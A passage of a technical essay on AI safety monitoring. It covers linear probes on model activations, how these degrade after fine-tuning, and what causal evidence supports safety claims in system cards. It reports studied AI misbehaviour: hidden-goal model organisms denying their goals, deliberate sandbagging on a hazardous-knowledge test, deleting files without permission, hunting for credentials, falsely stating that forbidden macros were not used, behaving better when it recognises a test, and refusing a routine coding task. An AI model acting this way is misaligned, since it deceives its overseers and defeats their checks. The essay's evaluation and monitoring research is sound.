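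Some researchers try to solve the labelling problem with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Their probes separated true from false denials with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 in five of the models, but only 0.63 in one trained to underperform at mathematics. Further tests suggested that this model may not have believed it had the goal, in which case its denials were not lies. If so, the successes are harder to interpret too, because training the other models to pursue a goal does not guarantee that they believed they had it.

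Another of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only when its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, with a false-positive rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to users of the free version. The model may not have had the goal of promoting the company when talking to those users, so the probe may have been right not to flag them. But an auditor who tested only the free version would have learned nothing about how the model behaved with enterprise customers.

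Reviewers can correct only some of these errors during deployment. They can check the alarms and count how many are true, but they don't see the cases the monitor misses. In the example with one bad response in 10,000, a monitor with 99% recall misses one bad response per million responses, which reviewers are unlikely to find by reading random samples.

#### Fine-tuning after calibration

The model may also change after the developer tests the monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, froze them, and retested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small trained additions to the weights did so in 43% to 54% of cases. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC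 below 0.70.

Probes for private information were the most fragile and probes for refusals the most stable. A modest fall in AUROC could again hide a serious loss of recall. For probes for high-stakes requests, the median fall in AUROC across all updates was only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

The information usually survived fine-tuning, and new probes recovered nearly all the lost performance. To see how a probe can get worse while the information survives, suppose the averages of two classes differ by (2, 0), each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Its AUROC is 0.92. If fine-tuning rotates the difference to (1.2, 1.6), the classes are as far apart as before, but the frozen probe measures only 1.2 of that distance and its AUROC falls to 0.80. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts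 through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a further test, this repaired all 111 damaged probes. Duan still recommends retesting after every fine-tuning, because the damage goes unnoticed unless someone measures it.

Training a model against a probe can also break the link between the probe's score and the behaviour it is meant to detect.

### Would a causal direction be safer?

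In the toy network, h2 agreed with the label on 90% of inputs even though the network didn't use it. On different inputs that agreement might disappear, but the output would still follow h1. A monitor that reads something the model uses may therefore work better on new inputs. This advantage lasts only while the rest of the network stays the same. Fine-tuning could make the network use h2 instead, or reverse the effect of h1, and a monitor that reads h1 would then fail. The next section describes changes of this kind in a Claude model. The developer has to retest the monitor after an update, whichever direction it reads.

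A causal test also leaves out most of what an operator needs to know. It does not measure how often a direction is active on harmless inputs, so it cannot give a false-positive rate. It cannot give recall either, because the model may produce the same behaviour in other ways. A test that uses staged examples is as vulnerable as a probe to differences between staged and real cases.

Choosing which direction to monitor by its causal effect can make the monitor worse. In the experiments by Jayabahu and by Sadeghi and Becker described earlier, directions with more influence on the model's answers were often worse detectors.

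### What a monitor should have to show

The developer should report recall at the false-positive rate that the operator can afford, counted per task, with a threshold fixed before the final test. The test also has to be large enough. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless tasks, 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most α requires

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05

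Gao calculates that m is 59 for a rate of 5%. For 1% it is 299, and for 0.01% it is about 30,000. The same formula applies to misses, so to demonstrate 99% recall, a monitor must catch every one of at least 299 independent bad cases. Few tests of deception include close to that many realistic cases.

Even a large sample gives no guarantee if real traffic differs from it. Gao set thresholds with 95% confidence that at most 10% of harmless tasks would raise an alarm, but two monitors raised alarms on 19% and 20% of the test tasks, an excess that chance alone would rarely produce. The harmless cases should therefore include difficult ones, such as honest answers where lying would have been advantageous and legitimate work on computer security. Results should be reported separately for each kind of misbehaviour and each setting, since an average can hide a setting in which the monitor detects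 nothing.

The probe should be compared with the baselines described earlier and with a good text monitor that sees the same conversation at the same moment. In Gao's test on high-stakes requests, adding a probe to a simple text classifier raised recall from 38% to 64% at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate. That improvement is a good reason to use the probe, whether or not the model itself uses the information the probe reads.

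A causal test is useful when the operator wants to do more than raise an alarm. If the system will respond by steering the model away from the behaviour, the developer has to show that steering works and does little other damage. When two properties coincide in all the available data, an intervention can also help by showing which of them the direction affects, but new examples that separate the properties are better evidence for a monitor. A developer might also use an evaluation-awareness probe to argue that a model behaved well for some reason other than recognising a test. Predictive accuracy isn't enough to support that argument, because it is a claim about what caused the behaviour.

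## Safety claims about why a model acts as it does

Predictive accuracy can be enough for a monitor, but not for a claim about what caused a model's behaviour. Developers make such claims in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. They usually claim that a representation causes a behaviour, that the model does not rely on the representation, or that changing the representation fixes the behaviour.

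### Matching claims to Pearl's hierarchy

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence allows. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy, with refusal as their example.

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
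| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, would a different activation have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

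The difference between the last two levels matters when effects cancel. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, an intervention makes a model refuse 20 that it used to answer and answer 20 that it used to refuse. The refusal rate does not change, so the average effect is zero, but the intervention changed the outcome on 40 prompts.

Joshi and colleagues give three main examples of claims that go beyond their evidence. In the first, researchers patch a set of components, see the behaviour change, and call the set "the mechanism". The patch shows that these components can change the behaviour, but others may be able to as well, and the model may not need this set. In the second, researchers train an SAE whose features reconstruct the activations well and have high-scoring descriptions, and conclude that they have found the model's own concepts. But quite different sets of sparse features can fit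 the activations about equally well. In the third, researchers find a steering vector that makes a model more honest and conclude that the model represents honesty along that direction. The vector may mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. This result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it doesn't mean that half of the claims were wrong. They treat "encodes" as potentially a counterfactual claim, but acknowledge that it may only be a convention of the field.

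They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without extra assumptions or supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about a single activation. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The harder problems are choosing a sensible replacement value and showing that the activation represents the concept named in the claim.

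### "This representation causes the behaviour"

A representation can be active whenever a behaviour occurs without causing it, because something else produces both. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when a model called QwQ carried out an instruction, its reasoning more often showed no awareness of being tested (38.8%) than awareness (16.4%). The researchers suspect that the tasks that aroused less awareness were also less harmful, which could explain the difference even if awareness does not make the model more cautious.

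A probe can also distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts without explaining why a model mentions a test on one prompt and not on another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated the two kinds of prompts with an AUROC above 0.70 in six models. But a prompt's probe score only weakly predicted how strongly the model expressed awareness of a test, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19.

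To support a causal claim, a researcher needs to change the representation within its natural range and show that the behaviour changes as predicted, and by more than under matched controls. The representation should also vary with the behaviour when nobody intervenes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports both kinds of evidence. The researchers took transcripts in which an earlier version of the model had acted destructively, such as by deleting files without permission. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue it many times, with and without steering.

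Steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effects. In runs without steering, the positive-emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than in similar runs where the model stopped to think, and the other vectors were less active.

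An artefact of steering would not explain the pattern in the unsteered runs, so the agreement between the two tests is good evidence that these representations influence the behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are the main cause. The researchers chose the vectors from a large panel, and the natural differences in activation may be much smaller than the changes made by steering. Estimating the size of the natural effect would require steering by the same amount as those differences.

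#### One feature with two effects

The same system card shows why researchers should steer in both directions. In one transcript, the user wanted the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It began searching the computer's memory for them, and a feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" became active.

Suppressing this feature reduced the searching, as expected if the feature promoted it. But amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. In other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. A researcher who tested only one direction or one strength could therefore conclude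 that the feature causes such behaviour or that it prevents it.

#### Effects that change during training

A causal result also applies only to the version of the model that the researcher tested. Anthropic tried to explain how Mythos Preview's behaviour had changed during post-training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. The causal effects of individual features often changed during this stage, and Anthropic found no clear correlation between a feature's causal effect and the change in its activation.

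Suppose a feature has an average activation of 1 before post-training, and each unit raises the log-odds of a bad action by 0.3. After post-training, its average activation is 2, but each unit lowers the log-odds by 0.1, so the feature's contribution changes from +0.3 to −0.2. A researcher who multiplied the new activation by the old effect would estimate a contribution of +0.6 and wrongly attribute any increase in bad actions to the feature.

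In some cases, Anthropic could explain a change more easily by searching the training data for phrases or commands from the bad behaviour. The results suggested that training had directly reinforced similar behaviour, which may be a more useful explanation than a change in any single feature.

### "The model does not rely on this representation"

A failed probe cannot establish that a model's behavior does not depend on a property, because the model may store the property at another layer or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. An ablation with no effect cannot establish this either, because a refitted probe may still recover the property, or other components may compensate for its removal. A steering test with no effect has similar weaknesses.

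The evaluation-awareness probes described earlier provide an example. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a version of the same study, tested whether steering could counteract sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The model's accuracy was 58.6% normally and 15.6% when they instructed it to underperform. They then steered the instructed model with their probes' directions and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

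recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

The probes had AUROCs of up to 0.829, but recovery was below 5% at every steering strength the researchers tried, so steering raised accuracy by less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers hypothesize that the model does not use these representations when it sandbags on WMDP.

This is plausible, because a model told to answer badly can obey without considering whether it is being tested. But the interventions may also have been too weak. Nguyen and colleagues rescaled each direction and added or subtracted it at one layer, at strengths of only 0.5 and 1. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes could detect test prompts in many models, with AUROCs of up to 0.86, but that changing behaviour took strong interventions spread over several layers. The best layers for probing were usually in the first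 half of the network. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, by contrast, steering test awareness worked best near the end of the network, using directions from probes that were 93% to 95% accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt indicating that the model was deployed, which recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. Information about deployment in the prompt can therefore affect the behaviour, although the model may have treated the sentence as a new instruction.

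Steering with SAE features achieved a recovery of up to 25%, but this is weaker evidence of a causal role than it seems. WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy and a recovery of (25 − 15.6)/43, or about 22%. Steering that only stopped the model from deliberately choosing wrong answers could achieve that recovery without restoring any of its knowledge. One of the more effective features, with a recovery of 21.8%, represented Japanese emoticons. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the features may only have added noise.

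#### Stating a bound

Instead of claiming that a model does not rely on a representation, a researcher can state how large an effect the test rules out. Suppose the researcher runs n prompts with and without an intervention. The behaviour appears only with the intervention on b prompts and only without it on c prompts. The change in the rate of the behaviour and its approximate 95% interval are

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

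If n is 1,000, b is 12 and c is 10, the change is 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.1. The researcher can report that this intervention raised the rate by at most about 1.1 points on prompts like these. Since effects in opposite directions cancel, the researcher should also report that the intervention changed the outcome on 22 prompts, or 2.2%, with an upper limit of about 3.3%.

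If we treat the steered and unsteered runs in the sandbagging test as independent samples of 1,000 questions, the difference between them is uncertain by about 3.3 points either way. The results are therefore compatible with a recovery of up to about 13%. This bound is rough, and a paired analysis would probably give a tighter one.

A bound means little unless readers know how strong the intervention was. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scales every direction so that a push of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it, and tests pushes from −2 to 2. On this scale, a researcher could report that moving the activations by up to twice the difference between the two averages changed the behaviour by at most 1.1 points. As with any null steering result, the researcher also needs a comparison intervention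 that does change the behaviour.

### "Changing it fixes the behaviour"

An intervention can fix a behaviour without acting on its original cause. Editing experiments with GPT-J showed that researchers can change a model's answer by modifying a layer that tracing does not identify as important for the fact. Researchers who claim to have fixed a behaviour therefore need to show that the intervention works on new inputs and does little other damage, but they do not need to show that the model normally uses the altered representation.

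Counting only the corrected cases can make a useless intervention look good. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, researchers steered medical models when a probe predicted a wrong answer. One version corrected 45 of 300 answers but made 37 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.7 percentage points by the formula above, with an interval from −3.2 to 8.6. Another version corrected 38 and made 37 wrong. The probe also predicted a wrong answer at more than 93% of the intermediate tokens, so it did little to limit the steering to real errors. Larger steering tests, with 1,273 questions, changed accuracy by similarly small amounts.

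An intervention can also stop one problem by causing another. In the credentials example, suppressing the risky-code feature made the model continue the task by ordinary means, while amplifying it made the model refuse. Both reduced the searching, but the user had asked only for a routine code change, so a refusal would be a poor fix.

The developer should compare the intervention with a simpler alternative, such as a change to the prompt. In the sandbagging experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt worked far better than steering along any direction. The developer also has to repeat the test on the final model, because further training can change the effect of a direction.

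### How system cards use evidence from internals

For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used steering to estimate how much evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour. The researchers built three vectors: one for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each vector from the activations of an early version of the model during simulated conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, at about the highest strength that did not degrade the text. As a control, they used vectors built from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving.

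Suppressing evaluation awareness made the model mention being tested less often and behave somewhat worse. The largest effect was on cooperation with human misuse, while deception rose only slightly. This is evidence that recognising a test contributes to some of the model's good behaviour in tests. But prompts about tests and monitoring may also evoke general caution, so subtracting a vector built from them could make the model less cautious whether or not it recognises a test. Subtracting a control vector built from prompts that evoke caution without mentioning tests would help separate these explanations.

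Other claims in the card rest on reading activations without intervening on them. Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to turn activations into written descriptions. In one episode, Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited them and added a line of code stating that it had not. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to fooling a grader, although Mythos Preview had written nothing about one. Anthropic notes that it did not test whether this hidden awareness affected what Mythos Preview did.

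Anthropic's more recent cards also use evidence from internals to measure evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link evaluation awareness to a specific choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this score on 43% of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 36%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

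cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is important because a score of 6 implies a causal link. If the model would have made the same choice without recognising the test, the 43% says little about how far to trust the audit.

### A test of causal explanations

In *Would this change your answer?*, research for Anthropic's fellows programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can identify such links by reading activations. They built an automated system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short function with inputs called "max" and "min", and it misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When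 CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The main test used 1,294 claims about Gemma. A language model read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some versions, it could also use a tool for reading Gemma's activations, with a limit of five calls. The tools were activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders, which describe them in words, and SAE features with written descriptions.

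| Information available | AUROC with Claude Opus 4.8 | AUROC with GPT-5.5 | AUROC with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. Allowing more calls or showing more tokens did not help Opus either. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

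The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that CHIVE had edited and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. The predictor found a description that explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims. Less direct clues were common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already learn from the transcript.

Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of another tool in the prompt, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor became more confident that changing the default would make no difference.

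Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions such as steering and patching from the test because these could approximate the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The finding is therefore evidence against inferring causes from activation readings, but not against causal tests of internals.

In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what the result means for Anthropic's system cards. They note that the behaviours in their test were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations. The tools also did better in earlier work on models trained to have a hidden quirk. But they do not find the failure on simple, checkable cases encouraging, and they recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only "suggestive evidence" until an intervention confirms them.

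They also point out that claims about what a model believed often imply something about what it would have done had it believed otherwise. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview planned a way around a safety check while the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have tried the workaround had it thought doing so was illegitimate, and the descriptions alone cannot establish this.

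### Objections to a causal gate

A causal gate is a rule against accepting a safety claim based on a model's internals until an intervention supports it. One objection is that interventions can be as misleading as probes. Steering can activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and an ablation can break the model for reasons unrelated to the claim. This is a good argument against accepting every successful steering result, but not against requiring causal evidence. Probes and interventions tend to fail for different reasons, so a claim that passes both kinds of test is more credible than one that passes only one.

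Interventions also cost more than fitting a probe, and those on activations require access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often do not have. Interventions on prompts require only the ability to run the model and can be fairly cheap. In the CHIVE experiments, Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1.90 on the investigating model for each investigation of 10 to 15 experiments, excluding the cost of running the model under study. But editing a prompt cannot isolate a hidden belief as cleanly as a variable's name, so some claims will still require expensive tests. The developer can limit the cost by applying the gate only to causal claims, since a monitor needs to meet a predictive standard instead.

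A more fundamental objection is that researchers should care about whether a method helps with a practical task, not whether it reveals a mechanism. Neel Nanda and colleagues hold a version of this view and propose judging methods by their results on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if whatever produced it also holds in the situations that matter. This reply is convincing when a developer cannot test those situations, as with a model that might behave differently once it has more power, but less so when the developer can measure the outcome directly on realistic cases.

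Interpretability tools might also suggest explanations for researchers to test, which would be a good reason to use them at the start of an investigation without requiring causal evidence. But Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that a language model could often do the same. Given only a description of the behaviour, older Claude models included the right cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time in each example. Researchers should therefore compare the tools with asking a language model, though four examples are too few to show that the tools never suggest anything new.

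Redwood Research, an organisation that works on the risks of misaligned AI, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to take expensive action, such as withdrawing a model. Suppose a well-tested tool indicates that a model's proposed action would be disastrous, but no human can understand why. Redwood expects that decision-makers would not respond strongly, even if the tool were right.

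This argument is about what persuades people rather than what is true, so it does not remove the need for causal tests. But it suggests that passing one will often not be enough to convince a sceptic, who can dismiss bad behaviour under steering as a product of the steering itself. Evidence from internals would be more persuasive if it led researchers to an ordinary prompt on which the unmodified model did something plainly bad. Redwood Research warns that even this search needs limits, because with enough effort researchers might make any model look misaligned. It also sees a role for internals in interpreting bad behaviour that people have already observed and in developing ways to prevent it.

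The table below gives the minimum evidence needed for each kind of claim about a particular model version on a stated range of inputs.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| This representation causes the behaviour | Changes within the natural range affect the behaviour more than matched controls do, and the representation varies with the behaviour in unmodified runs | A push activates a pathway that the model does not normally use |
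| This representation caused this particular action | Changing only the representation, with the same context and random choices, changes the action | A researcher treats a description of the model's activations as the reason for its action |
| The model does not rely on this representation | A narrow bound on the effect of removal, with checks for remaining copies and compensation, and a comparison intervention that does work | The property survives the removal, or the test is too weak to detect its effect |
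| Changing this representation fixes the behaviour | The final model improves on new inputs, with acceptable side effects and better results than a simple alternative | The intervention spoils as many answers as it corrects, or makes the model refuse legitimate tasks |
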